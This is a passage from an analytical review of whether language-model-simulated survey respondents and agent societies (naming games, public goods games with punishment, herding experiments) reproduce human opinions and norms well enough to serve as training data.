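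Votes are an easy test, though, when the persona includes the voter's party. Tigre and Souto (2026), in *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?*, note that the correlation for political independents in 2020 was only about 0.02. Many questions about norms are probably more like predicting an independent's vote, since no single fact about a person settles whether she would let a stranger into a queue. Voting is also something people do, so even a perfect match would be little evidence that a model can predict what people approve of in one another.

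### Objections and replies

The first objection concerned the opinions a model gives without an assigned persona. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023) compared the distribution of each model's answers to multiple-choice Pew poll questions with the public's. It also tested whether assigning a model to a demographic group moved its answers towards that group's. According to Tigre and Souto's summary, models trained with human feedback gave answers closest to those of liberal, well-educated, higher-income and non-religious Americans. A society whose agents have no personas would start from these default opinions.

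Giving the model personas did not remove the problem. In 2023 political scientists at Vanderbilt University gave ChatGPT the profiles of 7,530 participants in the same election surveys and asked how warmly each felt towards groups such as Muslims, immigrants and the two parties, on a scale from 0 to 100. The averages looked reasonable, each within one standard deviation of the human average. But the simulated answers varied too little, and simulated partisans were more hostile to the other party than real ones were, often by 10 to 20 points.

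The simulated answers reproduced relations between variables less well. The political scientists used regression to estimate how each characteristic, such as age or income, is related to warmth towards each group. According to Tigre and Souto, 48% of the coefficients differed significantly between the simulated and the human data, and 32% of those had the opposite sign. The results also depended on the prompt, and the same prompt gave different answers in April and July 2023 because OpenAI had updated the model in between. So a validation result may no longer hold when the model behind a simulated society changes.

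*Machine Bias. How Do Generative Language Models Answer Opinion Polls?* (2025) presents a different diagnosis. The models it tested had a strong bias and little variance on each topic, but the direction of the bias changed at random between topics. This would be harder to correct than a steady liberal lean, which researchers could measure on a few questions and adjust for on the rest. With random biases, measuring a model's bias on immigration wouldn't help them predict its bias on queue-jumping. The two diagnoses are compatible, since a model can lean one way on average and still err unpredictably on particular topics.

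Lyman et al. (2025), from the university where silicon sampling began, replied that models differ in their data, architecture and alignment training, and often perform the same task in radically different ways, so no single study can rule them all out. They recommend a process for finding a model that suits a particular use. This is sensible advice for a researcher who has human answers to compare models against, but a developer who wants agents to replace human annotators usually lacks those answers and would have to collect them for every topic on which the models' biases might differ.

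### Matching every question but no person

Comparing answers one question at a time can miss a more basic failure. Suppose a survey asks whether it is acceptable (A) to let a friend join you in a queue and (B) to save a place for someone who is on the way. Half of the people approve of both, and half approve of neither. Among the simulated respondents, half approve only of A and half only of B. Each practice has 50% approval in both groups, but no simulated respondent gives the same pair of answers as any of the people.

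| | Approve of A | Approve of B | Approve of both | Approve of exactly one | Approve of neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Simulated respondents | 50% | 50% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The simulated respondents answer each question in the same proportions as the people do, but none gives the same pair of answers as any person. The people either accept both practices or reject both, so they seem to divide over a principle, perhaps whether one person can hold a place for another. A model trained on the simulated respondents would instead learn that accepting one practice means rejecting the other.

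Here the correlation between A and B would reveal the fault, but with three questions, correlations between pairs can miss it. Suppose a quarter of the human respondents approve of none of the three practices, and the rest approve of exactly two, split equally among the three possible pairs. Suppose a quarter of the simulated respondents approve of all three practices, and the rest approve of exactly one, split equally among the three. Both groups then have 50% approval on every question and no correlation between any two questions, but no simulated respondent gives the same three answers as any human respondent.

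Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, designed a measure for this. It treats each respondent's complete answers as a point and defines the distance between two respondents as their average difference per question. For each person, they find the distance to the nearest simulated respondent, and they take the 95th percentile of these distances, which describes people whom the simulation represents badly. They then divide by the same quantity computed between people:

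respondent coverage gap = *d*₉₅(people → nearest simulated respondent) / *d*₉₅(people → nearest other person).

A value of 1 means that the simulated respondents are as close to the people as another human sample would be. In the two-question example, each person is half the maximum distance from the nearest simulated respondent and gives the same answers as some other person, so the denominator is zero and the gap is infinite. Real surveys have many more questions, and two people rarely answer all of them the same way.

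Kumagae and Kaneko drew 100 questions each from the US part of the World Values Survey and from the 2024 election study. Six language models answered as people with given characteristics, such as women in their thirties. With each question, the models saw up to three of their own earlier answers. For comparison, the researchers simulated respondents with simple statistical methods. One drew each answer independently from the distribution of human answers to that question. Another, a Gaussian copula, also reproduced how strongly the answers to each pair of questions were correlated.

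| Respondents | Gap, World Values Survey | Gap, election study |
|---|---|---|
| Another sample of people | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gaussian copula | 1.04 | 1.09 |
| Independent draws | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Six language models | 1.20–1.28 | 1.28–1.37 |
| The same models, with each question's totals corrected | 1.13–1.15 | 1.18–1.23 |

All six models did worse than the independent draws, whose respondents have no coherent outlook. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the statistical methods learned from the same people the researchers tested them on. In the more informative last row, Kumagae and Kaneko forced every question's totals to match, and the simulated respondents were still further from people than the copula's were.

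The models failed in two ways. Some gave mostly typical sets of answers and matched no unusual people, so a society simulated with them would lack dissenters. Others, at least on the election study, gave combinations of answers far from any real person's, so their simulated society would contain dissenters who resemble no human group.

Adding simulated respondents helps little. When the researchers raised the number in each group from 100 to 10,000, the gap for three models fell only to between 1.09 and 1.13, while independent draws reached 1.00. Larger models, more reasoning and a full record of earlier answers narrowed the gap in most cases, but no setting matched the copula.

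### Answers that follow from the persona

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, asked whether a simulated respondent is more informative than a table of what similar people usually answer. They tested four models on 10 questions from the US General Social Survey and 16 from the World Values Survey in 63 countries. On the US questions, the table predicted an individual's answer correctly 58.9% of the time, and the best model only matched it. On the international questions, the table was correct 38.8% of the time, while the models were correct between 17% and 25% of the time when asked for a single answer.

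Predicting individuals matters little for training, because an agent doesn't have to reproduce any particular person. Chen and colleagues' results for whole populations are more relevant, and more favourable to the models. They measured these with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. The divergence from the US population was between 0.01 and 0.02 when a model gave the probability of each answer for a given kind of person, and between 0.06 and 0.09 when it played that person and gave one answer. The gap was wider on the international questions, with a divergence of about 0.04 for stated probabilities and 0.23 to 0.38 for single answers, leaving aside the smallest model, which seldom gave a usable distribution.

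So a model can estimate roughly how opinion divides and still fail to reproduce that division when it role-plays individual people. Simulated societies rely on role-play, since each agent speaks for one character. If a training signal has to show how much people disagree, asking the model directly how many people would approve may be better than polling a hundred agents.

Chen and colleagues also measured how far group membership determines opinion, using η², the share of the variation in answers that lies between groups. Suppose 60% of older people and 40% of younger people disapprove of saving places, and the two groups are the same size. Age then explains 4% of the variation. If 95% of older agents and 5% of younger agents disapprove, age explains 81%, although overall disapproval is 50% in both cases.

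On some real survey questions, the models greatly exaggerated how much political views explain people's answers. Political views explain about 10% of the variation in Americans' attitudes to gender roles, but 60% to 69% of the variation in the models' answers. For confidence in banks, the figures were 1.5% for people and up to 67% for a model. More capable models were no better. A marketing team that used the simulated answers to find the group with the strongest opinion would have picked the wrong group in at least half the cases.

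Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, examined this pattern in more detail. They built 14,000 personas from individual participants in the European Social Survey, 500 from each of 28 countries, and compared two models' answers to 15 attitude questions with the participants' own. The persona explained 19% of the variance in the human answers. It explained more variance in the models' answers, equal to 62% of the total human variance for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and 47% for OpenAI's GPT-5-mini.

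The simulated respondents' answers correlate at 0.59 and 0.55 with the estimated average answer of people with the same profile, but at only 0.28 and 0.26 with the answer of the person the profile describes. Real people's answers correlate at 0.44 with the average for their own profile, so the simulated respondents are more typical of their groups than real members are.

A check on the total amount of variation would not have caught this. The persona explains about 70% of the variation in Gemini's own answers, which implies that Gemini's answers vary almost nine tenths as much as people's. The total looks nearly right because Gemini exaggerates the differences between kinds of people, which offsets the missing variation within each kind. Critics who say the models flatten groups and critics who say the models stereotype them can therefore both be right.

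Running the same persona again did not restore the missing individuality, because the variation between runs was only 12% of the human variation that the persona leaves unexplained. When Suchecki and Florès hid the most influential attribute, the second most influential one took its place on 13 of the 15 questions. The model seems to apply a rule to whichever cue is closest in meaning to the question. Suchecki and Florès conclude that longer personas may make answers more predictable without making them more individual. They cite 19 experiments in which models were given rich data about particular people, but the models' responses correlated with those people's at only about 0.2. Agents built from interviews with 1,000 people are perhaps the most serious attempt to overcome this limit.

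Two agents in a simulated society disagree mostly because their personas differ. In real families and offices, many people with similar backgrounds disagree, and norms have to work among them too. A model that learns from the agents may assume that a user's age or religion reveals what she finds acceptable.

### Surveys of moral judgement

Most of these questions concern politics or general attitudes. The most direct evidence on norms comes from *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (Lam, Voo and Ma, 2026), which used the Singapore part of the World Values Survey. In that survey, 2,012 people rated 19 kinds of behaviour from 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always justifiable). GPT-5.4 answered 30 times for each person, using a persona with 14 characteristics. The table gives some of the average ratings, with standard deviations in brackets, for the version that asked the questions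 in small batches.

| Behaviour | People | Simulated respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Terrorism | 1.29 (1.12) | 1.00 (0.00) |
| Taking bribes | 1.39 (1.19) | 1.00 (0.00) |
| Benefit fraud | 2.51 (2.20) | 1.00 (0.00) |
| Avoiding a fare on public transport | 1.80 (1.66) | 1.44 (0.38) |
| Parents beating children | 3.33 (2.48) | 2.94 (0.48) |
| Homosexuality | 3.38 (2.99) | 5.05 (2.08) |
| Divorce | 4.14 (2.86) | 6.02 (1.24) |
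| Death penalty | 4.70 (2.99) | 5.39 (0.64) |

The simulated judgements match the human ones well. On 18 of the 19 behaviours, the average simulated respondent and the average person are on the same side of the scale's midpoint. The exception is divorce, where the simulated Singaporeans lean towards approval and the real ones towards disapproval. The simulated Singaporeans are also more tolerant of homosexuality than the real ones, which fits the liberal lean of models trained with human feedback.

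The simulated answers match the distribution of human answers poorly. On average across these behaviours and eight questions about immigration, they kept only 24% of the human standard deviation, and on seven of the behaviours they did not vary. The simulated respondents gave benefit fraud and terrorism the same rating, while people rated benefit fraud noticeably less severely. A model trained on these ratings could learn that both are wrong but not that one is worse. Learning that nobody tolerates bribery may seem harmless by comparison, and some of the people who called terrorism justifiable may have misread the scale.

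Lam and colleagues found that putting all the questions in a single prompt made little difference to these results. The model did preserve about 70% of the spread in human answers about homosexuality, so it can represent moral disagreement when it recognises an issue as contested. It might preserve less of the disagreement over everyday norms, because fewer people write about it.

In *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?*, Galarnyk, Shah and colleagues (2025) studied such everyday norms using 400 rules of thumb that earlier researchers had drawn from advice columns, short stories and online forums. One hundred Americans had estimated how many people would agree with these rules, choosing among five options from "under 1%" to "over 90%". Each rule had 50 estimates. Such an estimate is close to what Bicchieri calls a normative expectation. Eleven language models answered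 the same question, and the team counted how many steps each model's answer was from the most common human answer.

With the best of three prompts, the closest models were on average about half a step away from the human answers. The wording of the prompt mattered a lot. GPT-3.5 Turbo was 1.7 to 1.9 steps away with a plain prompt and 0.5 to 0.7 when a table explained the options. For the smallest Llama model, adding a description of each option raised the error from about 0.8 steps to about 2.5. If a developer validates agents with one prompt and then runs the society with another, the validation results may therefore not apply.

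Galarnyk and colleagues then examined which group of annotators each model was closest to. Nine of the eleven models were closest to people aged 18 to 29, and the other two to people aged 30 to 39. Eight models were closest to annotators with incomes of $75,000 to $100,000, and three, including GPT-4o, to those with incomes under $30,000. All eleven were closest to people who had never married and had no children. The researchers conclude that the models align with younger and wealthier adults. The evidence is fairly consistent for age but mixed for income, and splitting 100 annotators by income leaves small groups. The annotators also agreed with one another no better than chance on a standard measure, so their most common answer is an unreliable reference point.

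### Validity for a particular use

D'Ecclesiis, Castellacci and Ahmadi (2026) give the most developed recent defence of silicon samples in *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples*. They accept nearly all of these faults but argue that a sample can fail in one respect and remain useful in another, so researchers should test the property that their purpose requires. They distinguish three kinds of validity. A sample has predictive validity if its answers match those of the real individuals being simulated. It has distributional validity if its answers have the right average, spread and shape. It has substantive validity if analysing it would give the same results as analysing the human data, for example about which groups are more favourable.

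They tested this with four models and more than 10,000 respondents to a 2024 Eurobarometer survey of attitudes to AI at work in the 27 countries of the European Union. Conventional machine learning, trained on the real answers, predicted individuals better than any of the models. But its predictions varied only about half as much as people's answers, while GPT-4.1 mini's varied around 80% as much. On general attitudes and expected effects, the models put age and education groups in nearly the right order, with correlations mostly above 0.98, but they usually exaggerated the differences between the groups.

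The errors were largest for concrete uses such as monitoring staff, assessing their performance and dismissing them automatically. All four models underestimated how favourable people were to these uses, by between 0.26 and 0.69 points on a four-point scale. These questions come closest to the issue of what an employer may do. D'Ecclesiis and colleagues warn against assuming that a model which reproduces one attitude will reproduce another, even within the same survey.

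Their position applies Sargent's principle of operational validity to survey data, and it seems right. A researcher who wants to find confusing questions before a survey goes out needs very little fidelity. Training a model on norms requires the right distribution of answers and the right relations between groups, even on topics that nobody has checked. Under this framework, silicon samples are acceptable for pilot studies, but none of those described here meets the standard for training data. Their loss of variety is a particular concern because repeated training on model output can reduce variety further.

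### Correcting a simulated sample with a human one

If simulated answers are cheap and biased, and human answers expensive and accurate, it makes sense to combine them. Prediction-powered inference is a statistical method for doing so. Researchers generate a large simulated sample, ask a small number of real people the same question, and use the difference between the two on those people to correct the large sample. With *N* simulated answers *f*(*xᵢ*) in the large sample, and human answers *yⱼ* for *n* checked cases, the estimate is

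corrected mean = (1/*N*) Σ *f*(*xᵢ*) + (1/*n*) Σ (*yⱼ* − *f*(*xⱼ*)).

Suppose 70% of 10,000 simulated respondents approve of letting a friend join a queue. Researchers ask 200 real people the same question and also simulate each of them. Of the 200 people, 58% approve, compared with 68% of their simulated versions, so the simulation overstates approval by 10 percentage points. The corrected estimate is 70% + (58% − 68%) = 60%. This is higher than the 58% found among the 200 people because their simulated approval was 68%, against 70% for the full sample, which suggests that they are slightly less approving than the full sample.

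How much this helps depends on how closely the simulated answers match individual people's answers. The 200 human answers alone have a standard error of about 0.035. If the simulated and human answers differ in 20% of the checked cases, the corrected estimate has a standard error of 0.031, a small improvement. If they differ in 40% of cases, the standard error rises to 0.044, and the human answers alone would give a more precise estimate.

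A refined version avoids that loss by giving the simulated answers less weight when they correlate poorly with human answers. With a very large simulated sample, *n* human answers give as precise an estimate as *n*/(1 − *r*²) human answers would alone, where *r* is the correlation between simulated and human answers. At the correlation of 0.28 that Suchecki and Florès found for Gemini, 200 human answers would give the precision of about 217, saving the researchers about 17 interviews.

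The correction also requires that the checked people come from the same population as the large sample, and that researchers simulate both groups with the same model and prompt. If people who disapprove are less likely to reply, the measured error is wrong. In simulations of a related correction, Tigre and Souto found that when people's answers affected whether they replied, the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value less than 1% of the time. D'Ecclesiis and colleagues mention a "mixed subjects design", proposed by other researchers in 2025, that follows the same logic and keeps the human answers as the standard.

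Correcting a simulation's estimates for the whole population can make them less accurate for a subgroup. Suppose a simulation estimates 68% for both women and men on a survey question, and the true figures are 68% for women and 48% for men. With equal numbers of each, the average error is 10 percentage points. Subtracting it from everyone gives 58% for both groups, so the estimate for women, which was right, is now 10 points too low. Tigre and Souto cite a study in which an overall correction increased the bias for women by 58.5% while reducing it for non-Hispanic white respondents by 44.7%.

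This problem is most severe in training, because a model learns from individual examples. If 700 of 1,000 simulated verdicts are approvals, the correction might show that there should be about 600, but not which verdicts are wrong. There might be 100 false approvals and no other errors, or 250 false approvals and 150 false disapprovals. The corrected average would be the same in both cases. Reversing 100 approvals at random would fix the total but leave most of the errors in place.

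Researchers could instead correct the average for each situation separately and train on those averages, but they would need human answers about every situation. With 200 people per question, the 9,662 questions in Stable Alignment would require about 1.9 million answers, which defeats the purpose of replacing annotators. Researchers could collect fewer answers by sampling the situations and training a second model on the human answers to predict the agents' errors. This would work only if the errors follow a pattern that carries over to new topics. *Machine Bias. How Do Generative Language Models Answer Opinion Polls?* reports random biases, which suggests that they often don't.

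## Comparisons with human experiments on norms and cooperation

Even accurate survey answers leave out much of what a simulated society has to reproduce. Respondents answer alone, lose nothing by their answers, and get no reaction from others. Whether people follow a norm depends on what they lose by following it and on what others do. Social scientists measure these effects in experiments, and several research groups have now run language-model agents through similar ones.

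### Agents built from interviews

Silicon samples mostly give the typical answers of a group. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) tried to capture individuals. An AI interviewer talked with 1,052 Americans for about two hours each about their lives and their views on social issues. To simulate a participant, the researchers put the whole transcript, 6,491 words on average, into a model's prompt and told the model to answer as that person. Participants and simulations then answered the same General Social Survey questions, played the same economic games and went through the same five experiments.

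People don't always agree with themselves. When participants took the survey again two weeks later, they repeated 81.25% of their answers. The agents matched 68.85% of the original answers. Park and colleagues divide the second figure by the first:

normalised accuracy = 68.85% / 81.25% = 0.85.

The study's headline figure of 85% is therefore relative to how consistently people repeated their own answers. Agents given only demographic details, such as age, race and political ideology, scored 71%, so the interviews helped. Scaling by consistency is reasonable, since nobody can predict answers that people give at random, but it can make a simulation look more accurate than it is. If people answered a yes-or-no question by tossing a coin, they would repeat their answer half the time. An agent that also tossed a coin would match them half the time, so its normalised accuracy would be 100%.

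A revised version of the study uses Claude Opus 5.5 and gives it each person's answers to other survey questions as well as the interview. These simulations match about 73% of a person's answers, while people match about 80% of their own answers when asked again two weeks later. The simulations also reduce the stereotyping that Suchecki and Florès described. Simulations based on demographics agreed with the real person on 61% of answers and with a simulation of nobody in particular on 75%. With interviews and survey answers, agreement with the real person rose to 73% and agreement with the simulation of nobody in particular fell to 64%.

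None of this helped with the economic games, which participants played for real money. In the dictator game, for example, one player decides how much of a sum to give to another. The table shows the average error, on a scale from 0 to 1, of several ways of predicting a person's choices.

| Prediction | Average error |
|---|---|
| Random guess | 0.39 |
| The average choice, for everyone | 0.28 |
| Simulation from demographics | 0.27 |
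| Simulation from the interview | 0.28 |
| Simulation from interview and survey answers | 0.29 |
| The person's own choices two weeks later | 0.21 |

No simulation predicted people's choices noticeably better than assuming that everyone made the average choice. The simulated participants chose closer to what would earn the most money than real people did, and giving the model more information about each person did not change this. An open model fine-tuned on participants' own data made the opposite error and contributed too much. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal the values people express without showing how those values affect their behaviour when money or reputation is at stake. That is a serious gap for training, because many norms exist to make people share or cooperate when it is against their own interest.

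Across the five experiments, the simulated effects correlated at 0.92 with the human ones but were too large by a median factor of 4.9 (8.2 for simulations from demographics). One of the experiments tested how perceived intent affects blame. Agents that exaggerate effects in this way might blame deliberate harm more than accidental harm, as people do, but make the difference far too large.

### The naming game

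Park and colleagues' agents acted alone, but researchers need a group to test whether norms form among agents as they do among people. The simplest group experiment is the naming game. Two players each choose a name for something without consulting each other. Both gain points if the names match and lose points if they don't. The players then switch partners. Nobody sees the whole group or earns anything for bringing it to agreement, so a shared name can arise only from these separate meetings.

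Damon Centola and Andrea Baronchelli showed in 2015 that groups of people arrive at a shared name in this way. In 2018 they and two colleagues added committed participants who always used the same alternative name. Once the committed participants made up about a quarter of the group, the rest adopted that name.

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, ran the game with 24 copies of a language model. Each agent chose from ten letters, which its prompt listed in random order, and could see its last five interactions. Agents gained 100 points for a match and lost 50 for a mismatch. Groups running each of the four models reached a consensus, three of them within about 15 rounds. Groups of 200 agents and groups choosing from 26 letters also reached a consensus.

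The agents chose some letters more often than others, even when single agents had no preference. Flint Ashery and colleagues traced this bias through the first few meetings of a Llama 3.1 agent that could choose only Q or M. The agent chose M 50.8% of the time in its first meeting, 48.7% in its second and 56.3% in its third. The rise in the third meeting came from how the agent used its memory. An agent that had played M and met Q, then played Q and met M, returned to M 84.8% of the time. An agent with the letters swapped in its history returned to Q only 45.1% of the time. The two figures would be equal if the model treated the letters alike. Later meetings amplify the imbalance, because agents meet M more often and succeed with it more often.

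Testing agents individually would have missed this bias. Even if a developer checks each agent's opinions against a survey, the agents may talk and reach a verdict that none of them favoured at the start.

Committed minorities changed the convention here too, but the share of the group they needed was 2% in one case and 67% in another, depending on the model and on which letter the group already used. Some Llama 3.1 groups abandoned the less favoured letter without any committed agents. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, repeated the test with twelve small open models and could estimate a tipping point for seven. Two tipped at 20% and the others at 30% or 40%, whereas the threshold in the human experiments was between 21% and 25%.

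Group size can also affect which convention agents adopt. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) reports a follow-up in which Flint and colleagues studied eleven pairs of competing words. Interaction could strengthen or reverse a preference that single agents already had, or create one where they had none. Above a threshold size, groups always settled on the same word. This threshold ranged from two agents to about ten thousand, depending on the model and the words. So with the same model and prompt, a group of 24 agents might settle on either word, while a group of a thousand would always settle on the same one.

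Reaching a consensus is weak evidence that agents resemble people, because much simpler agents reach one too. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) describes the standard mathematical version of the game. Every agent starts with an empty vocabulary, and in each meeting one agent says a word to another agent. If the listener already has the word, both delete all their other words. If not, the listener adds it. These rules alone bring a whole population to a single word.

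The game also tests only part of what a norm involves. Players come to expect that others will say M, which makes it a descriptive norm, but nobody thinks that others ought to say it, as an injunctive norm would require. Players lose points because of the game's rules, not because anyone disapproves.

Even when agents and people produce similar results, they can differ in ways that matter to users. In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026), pairs of people formed conventions, and so did pairs of agents, but mixed pairs consistently failed, even after the researchers prompted the model to make descriptions in mixed pairs about as long as those people send each other. A model trained on conversations among agents would later have to deal with people, so learning to coordinate with other agents may be of little use.

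### Public goods and punishment

Disapproval enters the picture in the public goods game, the standard experiment on cooperation. In Bin Tareaf's version, four players each receive 20 points per round and decide how many to put into a common pool. Every player then receives 0.4 times the total, whatever they put in. A player who contributes *c* therefore ends the round with

20 − *c* + 0.4 × (total contributions).

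If everyone contributes everything, each player gets 32 points. If one player keeps all 20 while the others contribute fully, that player gets 44 and the others get 24. For each point contributed, the contributor loses 0.6 points and the other three players gain 0.4 each, so each player does best by keeping everything even though the group does best when everyone contributes.

In human experiments, people begin by contributing about half of their points. Contributions then fall over the rounds, largely because many people cooperate only as long as others do. Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter showed in 2000 that contributions rise when players can punish each other. In the version that Bin Tareaf gave to the agents, a player can spend one point to take three from someone else. If the three contributors in the example each spend two points on the player who kept everything, that player drops from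 44 to 26, which is less than the 32 that full cooperation would have earned. Each punisher also drops from 24 to 22, but many people punish anyway.

Punishment does not increase cooperation equally everywhere. In 2008 Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Gächter reported a similar experiment from 16 cities around the world. In some cities, participants also punished people who had contributed more than they had, and where this was common, punishment increased cooperation much less. Because human behavior varies, a simulation has to reproduce a set of patterns, including the initial contributions, their decline and the response to punishment.

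Among Bin Tareaf's agents, first-round contributions were close to the human average for eight of the eleven models with complete data, but last-round contributions were close for none. The table shows examples as shares of the 20 points.

| Players | Round 1 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|
| People | about 50% | about 15% |
| Simple rule-based agents that cooperate if others do | 48% | 7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 15% | 0% |
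| Qwen3-14B | 50% | 50% |
| Mistral-7B | 54% | 78% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 50% | 99% |

Seven models contributed more at the end than at the beginning, three contributed the same amount, and one contributed less. The rule-based agents, which follow an old theory of conditional cooperation, matched the human pattern much more closely than almost every language model did. Most of the language models would have passed a validation based only on their first answers.

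Allowing punishment lowered last-round contributions in four of the nine models that allowed a comparison, in the worst case by 53% of the endowment. In the median model, agents bought punishment in 97% of runs. Models that spent more on punishment tended to show larger falls in contributions (a rank correlation of −0.84), and contributions did not change in the two models that never punished. Bin Tareaf concludes that the agents understand that they can punish, but that groups of them respond to punishment in the opposite way from people. Contributions can also fall among people, given the results from the 16 cities, but it would be odd to take those groups as the standard for how sanctions should work.

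This is the clearest failure of process match in the experiments so far. Training on these games might teach a model that people keep giving to those who give nothing back, or that a reprimand makes people behave worse. The evidence is limited, because Bin Tareaf used models small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, the human figure for punishment comes from a single experiment, and the agents' cooperation also depends on how the prompt is formatted. Frontier models might match the human process more closely, or they might only cooperate more.

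### Following the herd

People look to others when they are unsure what to choose, and language model agents seem to do so even more. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) adapts the Music Lab, an experiment from 2006. In the original, participants chose among 48 unfamiliar songs. Some did not see other people's choices. The rest were split among eight separate "worlds" and saw how often earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song. Chance differences at the start grew, so different songs became hits in different worlds.

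Hashemi and colleagues generated 48 new songs and had 13 language models play the participants, with almost 13,000 agents per model. Each agent picked four titles, read the lyrics and decided which songs to recommend. One group saw no information about other agents. Agents in eight worlds saw the titles in random order with the number of recommendations next to each, and agents in another eight saw the titles sorted by popularity.

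To measure herding, the researchers compared each song's share of recommendations in a world, *p*(*i*), with its share in the group without information, *q*(*i*), using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ *p*(*i*) log(*p*(*i*)/*q*(*i*)). On average, the agents' divergence was about nine times the human figure with titles in random order, and four times with titles sorted by popularity. The divergence grows faster than the shift in shares, so these ratios make the difference sound more extreme than it is. If two songs each get half of the recommendations when agents choose independently, a shift to 60% and 40% gives a divergence of 0.02. A shift to 80% and 20% is three times as large but gives a divergence of 0.19, almost ten times as much.

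People also corrected their mistakes better than the agents did. In 15 of the 16 human worlds, later choices matched the songs' independent appeal more closely than earlier ones did. This happened in only some of the agents' worlds, and the average change was close to zero when titles were sorted by popularity. More capable models followed the crowd less, and GPT-5 came near the human level in the sorted condition, but even they did not reliably correct themselves.

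The comparison is not exact, because people listened to songs and downloaded them, while agents read lyrics and recommended them. Hashemi and colleagues say that only a matched human experiment could rule out these differences as the cause. One difference probably works against their conclusion, because people favour items at the top of a list, and some of the apparent human herding in the sorted condition may have been this preference.

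Other researchers doubt that agents follow the herd the way humans do. In *Herd Behavior* (2025), agents answered multiple-choice questions after reading what their peers had supposedly chosen. How much they conformed depended mainly on how confident they were in their own answer relative to how confident their peers seemed. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) objects that this set-up involved no interaction, since a single agent read a fixed summary, and that frontier models recognise the classic conformity experiment behind it. When agents discussed the questions at a simulated round table, the herd effect shrank and in some configurations disappeared.

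The first objection does not apply to the song experiment, where the counts came from other agents' real choices. The second might apply, since an explicit popularity count is an obvious cue. The results are compatible if agents follow a visible count more readily than opinions they have to infer from a conversation.

When people had no information about others' choices, two random halves of the same group recommended almost the same songs, but when they could see counts, the outcome depended heavily on who went first. If verdicts on behaviour work the same way, a hundred agents who see a running tally might approve of saving places in a queue in one run and condemn it in the next. The tally may sway agents less on topics where the model already strongly favours one verdict, which is unlikely for an unfamiliar song. Still, when generating training data, it would be safer to collect every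 agent's verdict before any of them sees the others'.

### Results that a model may remember

Most of these experiments are famous, and language models' training text contains many descriptions of them. An agent that contributes half its points may be repeating a textbook, which is the selection bias that Larooij and Törnberg warn about. In that case, the match with human results would not be evidence of how the agent behaves in situations no textbook describes.

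In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, Barrie and Törnberg (2025) argue that agents in the naming game agree because the models learned from their training data that players in such games do. They showed a model the game's instructions and asked whether it recognised the set-up, what the best move was after a success, and how the game would end. The model identified the set-up as a coordination game, recommended repeating whatever had worked, and predicted rapid agreement.

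In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery and colleagues answer that the models had misidentified the game they were supposedly recalling. Every model they asked described it as a two-player game, which is all that the prompt describes. The recommended strategy, sticking with what worked, would prevent agreement in a larger group. If one pair settles on K and another on R, the four players never agree. The reply also points out that a script ending in consensus cannot explain why a committed minority could overturn one, or why some Llama 3.1 groups gave up a letter they had already agreed on. Since any letter will do, published results cannot determine which one the agents should choose.

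These are good reasons to think that the agents were not replaying a known outcome. But the reply relies on the collective bias and the abandoned conventions, which have no established human counterpart, so the evidence against memorisation also makes the agents look less like people. Flint Ashery and colleagues can accept this because they set out to study groups of agents, not to substitute them for human participants, but anyone who wants to train on such a group as a stand-in for people cannot. The researchers also concede that memory may be a real problem elsewhere. In informal tests with the ultimatum game, most models gave the existing literature as the basis for their choices.

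In that game, one player proposes how to split 100 points and the other accepts or rejects. Rejection leaves both with nothing, yet people often reject offers below about a third. Bin Tareaf tested for memorization by changing the payoffs so that a player who rejects gets 40 points. The player then does better by rejecting anything below 40 and accepting anything above it. Only one of the twelve models, a small version of DeepSeek's R1 trained to reason, did this. Qwen3-32B rejected offers up to 30 and accepted 33 and 37, so its threshold was roughly the same as people's in the original game. Qwen3-8B accepted everything, even an offer of 10 when rejecting it would have earned 40.

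Bin Tareaf thinks Qwen3-32B remembered its threshold. That is plausible but not certain, because the model had no clear threshold in the original game and might also have arrived at one near 30 by miscalculating. Its behaviour in the prisoner's dilemma is harder to explain without memory. In this game each player normally earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, and in repeated games people defect more often in the last round. Bin Tareaf altered the payoffs so that cooperating was always better. Qwen3-32B then cooperated in all of the first nine rounds but defected in 32% of final rounds, even though it had nothing to gain by defecting.

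His version of the naming game shows how easily a researcher can misread such evidence. Six models agreed on a name almost at once, always the first on the list, which looked like pure recall. But every agent had received the same list in the same order. When each agent got its own shuffled list, most groups still converged on the same name as one another but took roughly 1.5 to 2.5 times as long. The agents had been using the shared order as a shortcut, and without it they did some negotiating. Whether the models said they recognised an experiment did not help predict their behaviour in any of the games, which supports Flint Ashery and colleagues' argument that a model can recognise a game without following its script.

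Memory doesn't explain every success either. Luke Hewitt, Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues found in 2024 that GPT-4 predicted the average effects of unpublished survey experiments about as well as those of published ones. However, people in those experiments answered alone, and the altered games suggest that the agents' problems arise mostly after the first move.

### Learning an unfamiliar norm

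The surest way to exclude memory is to invent the norms. Li and colleagues did this in NormGym, whose definition of a norm came up earlier. A newcomer enters a community, such as a café drawn on a grid, where six to ten agents follow a rule that nobody states. The rules are arbitrary on purpose. There are 50 of them, in four families:

- Access: for example, everyone must leave through the left door.
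- Procedure: for example, nobody may move on two turns in a row.
- Coordination: the queue at the counter must have a certain shape, such as one step to the right and then straight back.
- Allocation: for example, each of three social groups has its own seating area.

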